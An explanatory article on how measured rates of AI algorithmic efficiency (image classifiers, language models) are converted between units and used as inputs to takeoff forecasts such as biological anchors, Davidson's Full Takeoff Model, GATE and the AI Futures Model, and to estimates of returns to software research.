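# Measured algorithmic efficiency gains as inputs to AI takeoff models

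## What does it mean for AI software to become three times more efficient in a year?

Software progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in algorithms or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less computing power. Many sources call it algorithmic progress, and researchers usually state it as a yearly rate. AI software has become three times more efficient in a year if reaching the same capability takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. The best-known estimate is close to that rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Other published estimates range from about twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

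The spread matters most to people who forecast AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems approach and then pass human ability across most mental work. They need a number for software progress in their models, and most take it from measurements of this kind.

### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Developers train it by feeding it text, checking how well it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusting the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. Computers do all of this with arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

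Training a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 9e24 in the usual shorthand.

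Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict general text. It is usually measured by loss, the model's average error in those predictions, so lower is better. Post-training covers the later stages that shape how the model works, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeded.

Loss falls in a regular way as compute rises. Kaplan's team trained transformers across a wide range of sizes and found that, when developers choose the best model size for each budget, loss follows a power law:

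L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α of about 0.05

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and how the text is split into tokens. Because the exponent is small, doubling the compute lowers loss by only a little over 3 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 per cent. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies by ten, the relation is a straight line called the scaling curve. It is an empirical regularity that nobody has derived as a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that slopes differ between experimental regimes and that the fit holds only locally.

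### Moving the curve to the left

Suppose a research team finds a better way to filter training data or adjust a model's parameters. It can then train a model to a lower loss with the same compute, or reach the old loss with less. On a plot of loss against compute, the whole curve shifts to the left. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho defines software progress as this leftward shift. He avoids the term "algorithmic progress" because some, perhaps most, of the shift may come from better data.

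The length of the slide is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the training compute that a given performance takes. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out a procedure for measuring it. They had post-training techniques in mind, but the steps suit any improvement:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance p.
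2. Train with the same C and the improvement, and record the new performance p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Step 3 is difficult because usually nobody has trained the bigger old-style model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much training compute. So the gain on those tests was more than 20, but it isn't known how much more.

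If a model took 9e24 FLOP to train, and a year later better software lets developers reach the same capability with 3e24 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is three. A training run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the software's compute-equivalent gain over a reference year. With the earlier year as the reference, the new run's effective compute is 3 × 3e24, or 9e24 FLOP.

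A developer with 9e24 FLOP can use the improvement to train a more capable model instead of using less compute. Using all 9e24 FLOP with the new software gives an effective compute of 2.7e25 FLOP, and on the Kaplan curve a threefold increase lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. If software improves threefold again the following year, reaching the original capability takes only 1e24 FLOP. Effective compute means little without its reference year, because in that later year a run of 3e24 FLOP is equivalent to 9e24 FLOP with the software of one year before and 2.7e25 FLOP with the software of two years before.

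### Converting between units

Papers report the same rate as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year, as log points (natural logarithms) per year, or as a doubling time, the time in which software efficiency doubles and the required compute halves. A yearly factor of g equals log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year, ln g log points per year, or a doubling time of 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

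| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Log points a year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 0.23 | 0.52 | 16 |
| 2× | 0.30 | 0.69 | 12 |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 0.92 | 9 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 1.10 | 7.6 |
| 10× | 1.00 | 2.30 | 3.6 |
| 60× | 1.78 | 4.09 | 2.0 |

Doubling times make large differences between fast rates of progress look small. Efficiency gains of tenfold and sixtyfold a year have doubling times less than two months apart. Converting to annual rates also introduces rounding. If the compute needed halves every eight months, efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, which people then quote as threefold.

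Modellers use logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition. If software becomes three times as efficient in a year while a developer quadruples its physical compute, effective compute grows twelvefold, or by 0.48 + 0.60 = 1.08 orders of magnitude.

### From image classifiers to a yearly rate

Computer scientists measured algorithms in a similar way long before language models. With hardware held fixed, commercial solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 optimisation problems from industry and academia. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cited this result and applied the approach to deep learning.

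Hernandez and Brown started from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They used its score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a fixed target. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. They then trained later designs from open-source code, noted when each first matched that score, and multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images processed to estimate its training compute. By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass used half the compute. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the trend in computer chips, would have delivered an elevenfold gain over the same years.

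The 44-fold figure is sensitive to training schedules. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold. A small change to the training schedule of the later models often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown still thought their figure was too low as a measure of all progress, mainly because it counts only gains made after AlexNet and so leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved.

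"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also gave an early definition of effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and image classifiers had become 25 times more efficient to train. The paper multiplied the two to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, but described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of its work. Takeoff modellers have used the same multiplication since.

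Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to using a single fixed target. An old design can reach an easy target with modest extra compute but might need an impractical amount to reach a hard one, so the measured software gain depends on the target chosen. They gathered published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models and fitted one equation in which accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. The year term represents better software. They estimated that better software halved the required compute every nine months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

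The uncertainty is large, which is easier to see in yearly factors than in months. The paper's 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from roughly 4 to 25 months, which means efficiency grows by a factor of between about 10 and about 1.4 a year. The paper also states that software expands effective compute by about 101 per cent a year. This figure is a ratio of coefficients in an equation written in natural logarithms, so it means an increase of 1.01 log points, or a factor of 2.7, rather than a doubling every twelve months. That agrees fairly well with the nine-month doubling time.

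Ho and Besiroglu's team later applied the same statistical approach to language models, but the vision estimate is still in use. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting advanced AI, cites it as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in setting its baseline rate of efficiency improvement, so a measurement made on photographs is an input to a forecast about AI in general.

### Why takeoff models need the number

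A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects how quickly AI capabilities will grow around the point where they reach human level. One of the most detailed is in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, who is also first author of the paper on compute-equivalent gain. He defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them.

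Davidson measures the gap between those two points in effective compute. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If software alone had to cover four orders of magnitude at a steady pace, it would take 8.4 years at threefold a year, 4 years at tenfold and a little over 2 at sixtyfold. His full model is much more detailed than this calculation, since AI takes over more and more of the research along the way and the growth rates change.

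A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with physical compute roughly fixed. AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how much extra research each further doubling of efficiency requires. Analysts estimate this by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. An error in the measured rate of efficiency growth therefore distorts estimates of both the pace at which the loop starts and how strongly research feeds back into progress.

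### What a single rate takes for granted

"Threefold a year" means that the whole curve moves left by the same distance. In the power law above, threefold better software replaces C with 3C and leaves the exponent alone. On logarithmic axes, the old and new lines are then parallel, so the software saves the same fraction of compute in a small experiment at 1e18 FLOP as in a giant run at 1e26. If new software changes the exponent, the lines are no longer parallel, and the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured. Ho concedes in an essay for Epoch AI that parallel lines are an oversimplification, and some experiments suggest that a few important innovations help more at larger scale.

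A single rate also assumes the same gain for every capability, but early measurements differ by task. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months on images but about every 6 months in machine translation, where it rose 61-fold in three years. The gains from a single technique can vary even more across tasks, so an average would not describe its effect on a model. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training an existing model on human demonstrations and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many others.

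Even within one task, the rate depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated halving times for particular levels of ImageNet accuracy and got 7.7 months at 60 per cent and 0.67 months at 88 per cent, a more than tenfold difference. They also assumed that the pace had been constant from year to year. They had too little data to test this, and they warned readers not to take the constant rate as a finding.

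## How do takeoff models use a rate of software progress?

Forecasting models can use a measured rate of software progress in two ways. Some modellers extend it as a trend, so software keeps improving at the same pace no matter who does the research. Others use it as the starting value in an equation where the pace depends on how much research gets done, so the pace changes once AI systems do part of the research.

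Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) and Epoch AI's Direct Approach model extend a trend in software progress. Three other models use a research equation: Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy; Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025); and the AI Futures Model, which the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* released in December 2025. All five models use effective compute to track how far AI has advanced.

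### The loop from one rate to the next

The models with a research equation repeat much the same calculation for each short step of simulated time:

1. Software efficiency grows at the current rate, which raises the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can perform.
3. Automation raises research inputs, either because AI systems add labour or because a richer economy spends more on research.
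4. The larger inputs produce a new rate of software progress, and the calculation starts again.

The rule for step 2 is simplest in *GATE*. Below a lower threshold of effective compute, the automated share stays where it is today. Above it, the share f rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute C, until AI can do everything:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C_low) / (log C_high − log C_low)

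Here f₀ is today's share, and C_low and C_high are the two thresholds. Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI could perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks after a training run of 1e32 FLOP and all of them after a run of 1e36 FLOP. If the share rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute between those points, AI could do half of all tasks at about 3e33 FLOP.

For step 3, suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in software research. People can then concentrate on the other half and put twice as much work into each task. AI systems can also do far more of their half than people ever did, though the human half limits how much this helps. Davidson's best guess is that it adds at most another factor of four, so research effort rises between twofold and eightfold. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, his range for the multiplier on research effort is 1/(1 − x) to 1/(1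 − x)³. Automating a fifth of the tasks at most doubles research effort, while automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. He bases the exponent of 3 on evidence from the wider economy that he calls only weakly relevant.

Step 4 needs an equation that turns research into progress. *GATE* has the standard form from growth economics:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is the research input, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and φ sets how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. The modeller sets S to 1 at the start, so the initial growth rate is θ × I^λ. If the measured rate of improvement is 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 log points, then θ × I^λ must equal 0.92 at the start, which fixes θ once the modeller has chosen λ. Estimating the exponents requires further evidence, including a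 record of how much research produced the past gains.

Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years and research effort suddenly rose eightfold. If λ is 1, the next doubling would take about four months. If φ is positive, later doublings would take longer unless effort kept growing.

### Extending a trend to a date

Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She used the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on how long the model has to work on each training example. If each example takes a month of thinking instead of ten seconds, training takes about five orders of magnitude more compute.

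She then projected software, hardware prices and spending forward until the largest training run met the requirement. By Davidson's account, she assumed that software efficiency and the compute a dollar buys would each double every 2.5 years. In her projection, spending on the largest run rises to about $200 billion and then grows by only 3 per cent a year. If the requirement is around 1e36 FLOP, the largest run meets it in 2050. AI does none of the research in this projection, so the rate of software progress in the 2040s doesn't depend on what AI can do by then.

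The Direct Approach model has the same structure but sets the compute requirement differently. Epoch AI extrapolated a scaling law to estimate how much effective compute a model would need before a human judge had to read about a scientific paper's length of text to tell its writing from an expert's. The reasoning is that AI able to produce scientific work of that standard is likely to have transformative effects.

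The software part of the model has three parameters. The baseline is Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.78. A domain transfer multiplier raises or lowers the baseline, because progress on potentially transformative systems may be faster or slower than progress on image classification. A ceiling stops growth at a median of about five orders of magnitude above the 2023 level. Epoch's staff supplied the multiplier and the ceiling in an internal poll.

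The median multiplier is about 0.66, which reduces 2.5-fold a year to about 1.8-fold. However, the model's technical appendix gives a different baseline from the main text, with a mean of 0.55 orders of magnitude a year and 80 per cent of the draws between 0.35 and 0.75. An earlier staff poll gave exactly the same range, but Epoch announced in July 2023 that it had replaced the poll's range with the vision estimate, so probably nobody updated the appendix. With a baseline of 0.55, software would improve about 2.3-fold a year after the multiplier.

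### Why Cotra and Davidson chose a slower rate

When Davidson wrote his report, most measurements in particular domains showed software efficiency doubling every one to two years. He followed Cotra in assuming a doubling time of 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he describes this assumption as conservative. He defines AGI as AI able to perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

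The argument for a discount is that researchers concentrate on what benchmarks measure. Someone who wants a better ImageNet score can try an idea, see the score within days and keep whatever works. General intelligence had no such score in 2020, and nobody could afford the training run needed to test an idea at full scale. Progress on the benchmark could therefore be much faster than progress on the ability being forecast. Epoch's multiplier makes the same kind of correction, but users can see and change it.

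The discount was large. Doubling every 2.5 years is a 1.3-fold improvement a year, compared with 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold in the two image-classifier studies. The discount also made Cotra's dates later. At her rate, software efficiency doubles 12 times between 2020 and 2050, a gain of about 4,000-fold. At Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, it would make the same gain by 2036. Using that rate would make her forecast substantially earlier, though not by the full 14 years, because hardware and spending would have less time to grow. After spending levels off, Cotra's trends add about 0.25 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, so each order of magnitude takes nearly four years. With a 16-month doubling time for software, it would take less than three.

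Davidson estimated that a more aggressive software assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years in his model and speed up takeoff.

Later evidence gives the discount little support. Predicting general text is a much broader task than labelling photographs, yet Ho and Besiroglu's team found that progress on it was no slower. However, text prediction is a benchmark that developers have worked on intensively, so the result doesn't establish how fast software improves at abilities that nobody measures. Software and compute have both grown faster than Davidson assumed, and updating his model with newer figures moves its median date for AGI from the early 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

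### Letting AI change the rate

The Full Takeoff Model uses the 2.5-year doubling time for software efficiency only to describe past progress. Davidson compared it with an estimate, which he calls shaky, of how fast spending on software research had grown, and concluded that each doubling of cumulative spending had produced roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. The model uses this ratio, called the returns to software research, to simulate future progress.

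At first, only human effort grows. Davidson assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks. Cumulative spending on software research then grows by about 25 per cent a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.25 gives software growth of 31 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. So far, the measured rate has barely changed.

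In Davidson's takeoff model, software progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. Ten years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median of his 10,000 simulations. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two to go, and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) with one to go. AI also speeds up other parts of the model by helping to design chips and enlarging the economy that pays for them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does no research and about 5 if it does.

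His equation also accounts for the physical compute that software research needs for experiments. A shortage of compute can hold back progress even when AI researchers are plentiful.

*GATE* uses total spending on software research and development as its research input, and does not track AI researchers separately. Automation raises economic output, and the model calculates how much of that output a planner would reinvest to maximize people's consumption over time. AI therefore speeds up software research by increasing its budget. Epoch chose this design partly for simplicity, and suggests that anyone who expects human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

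*GATE* cites the two image-classifier studies and the language-model study for the pace of past software progress. Together they imply that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. *GATE* also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, and growth keeps slowing as efficiency rises toward it. When efficiency is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it grows half as fast as it would without the ceiling.

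Errors in the software rate quickly affect *GATE*'s results, because better software makes every installed chip more productive, while better chip designs help only newly bought chips. Epoch acknowledges that *GATE*, like the other models, leaves out efficiency gains that vary with scale.

The AI Futures Model breaks research effort down further, into experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. Throughput depends on coding labour and on compute for experiments. Taste means skill at choosing research directions and learning from results. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of the coding and its research taste improves, and both changes raise the growth rate of software efficiency. The growth equation has the same form as the one in *GATE*, with research effort in place of spending.

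The model starts with a parameter for how fast software efficiency grew in 2024. In May 2025, while working on an update to the earlier *AI 2027* forecast, one of the model's developers judged that the recent rate was about 6.3-fold a year. Several kinds of evidence together suggested about fourfold, and the developer raised that figure to allow for innovations whose benefit grows with scale, while stressing how uncertain the adjustment was.

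The form of the equation affects the forecast. The forecasters' previous model did not allow for software progress becoming harder, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve at twice the old rate forever. The new model includes diminishing returns and assumes that AI helps less before it can do all of the coding. These two changes account for about two years of a five-year delay in the median date for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms a leading company's best programmers. A correction in January 2026 moved the date slightly later again and made the predicted takeoff a little slower.

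The table gives each rate in orders of magnitude a year, with the yearly factor in brackets.

| Model | Parameter | Value | Where it came from | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Rate of software progress | 0.12 (1.3×) | Measured rates, lowered by judgement | Fixed trend |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Baseline rate of efficiency improvements, times a domain transfer multiplier | 0.40 (2.5×) before the multiplier, about 0.27 (1.8×) after it | Erdil and Besiroglu; Epoch AI staff poll | Fixed trend that slows near a ceiling |
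| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Software doubling time, converted into returns of 1.25 | 0.12 (1.3×) | Cotra's lowered rate | Starting point; AI labour speeds it up |
| *GATE* (2025) | Growth of software efficiency S | 0.23 to 0.40 (1.7× to 2.5×), the range it cites | Hernandez and Brown; Erdil and Besiroglu; Ho and colleagues | Starting point; research spending speeds it up |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | Software efficiency growth rate in 2024 | 0.80 (6.3×), a developer's estimate from May 2025 | Judgement from several estimates | Starting point; AI coding and research taste speed it up |

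The values in the table differ partly because they are estimates of different things. Cotra wanted a long-run average for algorithms that nobody had yet tested, whereas the 6.3-fold estimate covers recent progress in leading models, including gains from post-training.

### Forecasting a date and forecasting takeoff speed

A forecast of when AGI will arrive covers all the years between today's training runs and one that meets the requirements for AGI. It depends on the average rate of software progress over that period, and a small error in the rate accumulates. Takeoff covers only the last part of the period, after AI can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. By then AI is doing a good deal of the research, so automation multiplies the baseline rate at which people alone improve software.

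Davidson found that if the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap between the 20 per cent and 100 per cent automation thresholds makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of effective compute and has longer to speed up progress. In his model, a faster rate of software progress also brings AGI sooner, but it makes takeoff faster.

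Davidson uses two rates of software progress. His simulation starts with software doubling every 2.5 years, but when he discusses the time from AGI to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task), he writes that software already doubles roughly once a year. He argues that AGI would multiply research labour more than tenfold, so the next doubling would take a month or less. Starting from 2.5 years, a tenfold speed-up would give a doubling in three months. If the slower rate is right for general AI, his step to superintelligence is too quick, whereas the faster rate would make his dates for AGI too late.

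In the AI Futures Model, a change in the assumed rate affects the date less directly. Cotra and Davidson set the requirement in 2020 FLOP, independently of how fast software improves, so faster software always reaches it sooner. The AI Futures forecasters set theirs by extrapolating the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If software has been improving faster than the forecasters assumed, effective compute has also grown faster, so the observed rise in time horizons took more of it. The extrapolation then gives a higher requirement for automating coding, which cancels much of the effect of the faster rate on the date. The cancellation is weaker if growth in physical compute slows, because software then accounts for a larger share of the remaining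 growth.

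## How does the same rate become an estimate of returns to research?

The figure of 1.25 in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was an estimate of the returns to software research. These returns, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research inputs double. Analysts usually estimate r by dividing the measured rate of software progress by the growth rate of research inputs.

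### The research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed the research equation that *GATE* uses, to describe productivity in a whole economy. More research speeds up progress, but people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and ideas become harder to find. In symbols:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, R is research inputs and δ is a constant. The exponent λ captures the loss from parallel work, and β (φ in *GATE*) captures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it only 1.5-fold if λ is 0.6. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same research effort produces half the growth rate.

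Taking logarithms and then the rate of change over time gives:

growth rate of g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research inputs. If software improves at a steady rate, g_A doesn't change and the left side is zero. Growing research effort then exactly offsets growing difficulty, so β g_A = λ g_R, and therefore:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Analysts can therefore calculate r without knowing λ or β separately. Under steady growth, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so r is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative inputs.

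### Why r = 1 is the threshold

If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R in the equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows. If they are equal, r is 1 and software grows at a constant exponential rate.

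Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. One AI researcher doubles software efficiency with its first two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes two researchers three months to write six papers, and the third takes four researchers four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows because the work grows faster than the number of researchers, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. If that pattern continued, software efficiency would become infinite after eight months, though real software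 would reach some physical limit first.

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling after full automation takes a month and doing research in parallel loses no efficiency. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, so the fifth takes less than five days.

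### Dividing one growth rate by the other

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how AI automates research tasks. It assumes that research labour at leading AI companies grows by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. This assumption is based on OpenAI's staff, which grew by about 0.85 log points a year, and on headcount across AI companies, which grew by about 140 per cent a year (0.88 log points) after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

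If software improves threefold a year, g_A is 1.10 log points and r is 1.10/0.86, or 1.28. If it improves tenfold, r is 2.30/0.86, or 2.68. r equals 1 when software improves as fast as research labour grows, about 2.4-fold a year. Below that rate the feedback loop would fade, and the best-known estimate of software progress, threefold a year, is only slightly above it.

Tadepalli treats growth in research labour of 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year as plausible. The table shows r at both ends of that range and at the central figure.

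| Software progress a year | Research labour grows 1.9× | Research labour grows 2.4× | Research labour grows 3.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 3× | 1.72 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 10× | 3.60 | 2.68 | 2.00 |

With threefold progress, r can be above or below 1 depending on how fast research labour grew, but with tenfold progress it is well above 1 across the range of labour growth considered.

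### What four studies found

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. A better method is to fit λ and β to a record of how software and research inputs changed over time. This requires software growth rates for at least three periods even if noise is ignored, and far more data in practice. Few parts of AI have such a record, but computer chess does. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, have updated it frequently since 2013, so researchers can measure how much less computing each version needs to play equally well. The estimated r for chess is 0.83, which is below the threshold.

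In March 2025, Eth and Davidson collected the estimates that Erdil's team had made in several fields and added a rough one for algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the median class of algorithm had become 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they tell readers to treat with particular caution.

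In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated returns to research for language models. They measured research inputs by counting published papers on language processing and deep learning. They repeated the exercise for image classifiers.

| Field | Central r | Range | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
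| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image classifiers, counting authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Image classifiers, counting papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models, counting papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
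| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 | – | Eth and Davidson |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for chess and image classifiers include values both above and below 1. The range for language models is entirely above 1, though it covers only statistical uncertainty and would be wider if it allowed for doubts about paper counts.

Eth and Davidson argue that these figures are too low for AI research as a whole. Post-training might as much as double r, and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency gains might plausibly double it again. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. Davidson earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, although both may be somewhat too high.

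In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, arrived at a median of 1.2. They started from the estimate for image classifiers, which they considered the best data available, and adjusted it in five steps:

1. They doubled 1.4 to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to produce more capable AI researchers as well as more of them. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a multiplier of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5.
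2. They raised 2.8 to 4 to include post-training.
3. They lowered 4 to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
4. They multiplied 3 by 9/16 to get 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware on which to look for new easy gains. The fraction comes from the two image-classifier studies, which found doubling times of 9 and 16 months.
5. They subtracted 0.5 to get 1.2, because returns should worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits.

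The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the result depends heavily on each one. The same procedure gives about 0.6 without the doubling in the first step, and about 2.1 without the factor of 9/16 in the fourth. Davidson and Houlden set their range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the median by three. They put the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 60 per cent, but that probability follows from their choice of median and range.

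### What counts as a research input

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so a headcount measures only part of what goes into software research. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that counts both labour and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They assumed that a 1 per cent increase in compute adds 0.67 per cent to research input, because they guessed that compute takes up roughly two thirds of research spending. Growth in research inputs is then a weighted average:

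g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year

The 1.3 is the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute, and the 0.85 is the growth in its staff. With software growing by 1.1 log points (roughly threefold) a year, r is about 0.96. If Ho and Whitfill had counted staff alone, the same software rate would have given an r of 1.29.

The effect is much larger once compute stops growing. In a software intelligence explosion, AI adds labour but not chips, so only labour, which makes up a third of research input, grows with software. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumptions, every estimate of r must then be divided by three before it is compared with 1. The OpenAI estimate falls to about 0.3 and the paper-based estimate for language models to about 0.6.

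Davidson and Houlden use a similar equation but give labour a weight of one half. With that weight and the OpenAI figures, r is about 0.5 when compute is fixed. Their own correction for compute lowers r only from 4 to 3. They argue that the most useful experiments are almost as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of compute. Researchers therefore haven't been able to run more of these experiments over time, and growth in compute may have contributed less to past progress than the budget share suggests. The choice between the two corrections affects the estimate more than any plausible error in the headcount.

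It is also hard to decide which researchers to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that a study of chess engines could count the people who work on leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in inputs means a lower r. The same choice arises in AI, where OpenAI's staff count leaves out academics whose ideas the company uses. A count of language papers leaves out work on images that improved language models, such as the residual connection, a shortcut between the layers of a neural network that came out of computer vision and is now standard in transformers. Ho and Whitfill think academic research inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including academics would raise r.

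Research spending is an imperfect proxy for the number of researchers. If companies bid up researchers' pay, spending can double without doubling the research done. A new recruit may also contribute less than the average existing researcher.

### Whether the two growth rates belong together

The r of 1.28 comes from dividing a software rate from one period by a labour rate from another. The threefold estimate is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023 by many organisations, while the staff figures come from leading companies after late 2022. If research effort grew more slowly before ChatGPT, the ratio understates the returns over the longer period. The paper counts suggest it did. An r of 1.89 with software growing by 1.1 log points a year implies that research inputs grew by about 0.58 log points a year, or 1.8-fold. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch in the main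 calculation, where the software rate rests mainly on data from April 2024 to November 2025.

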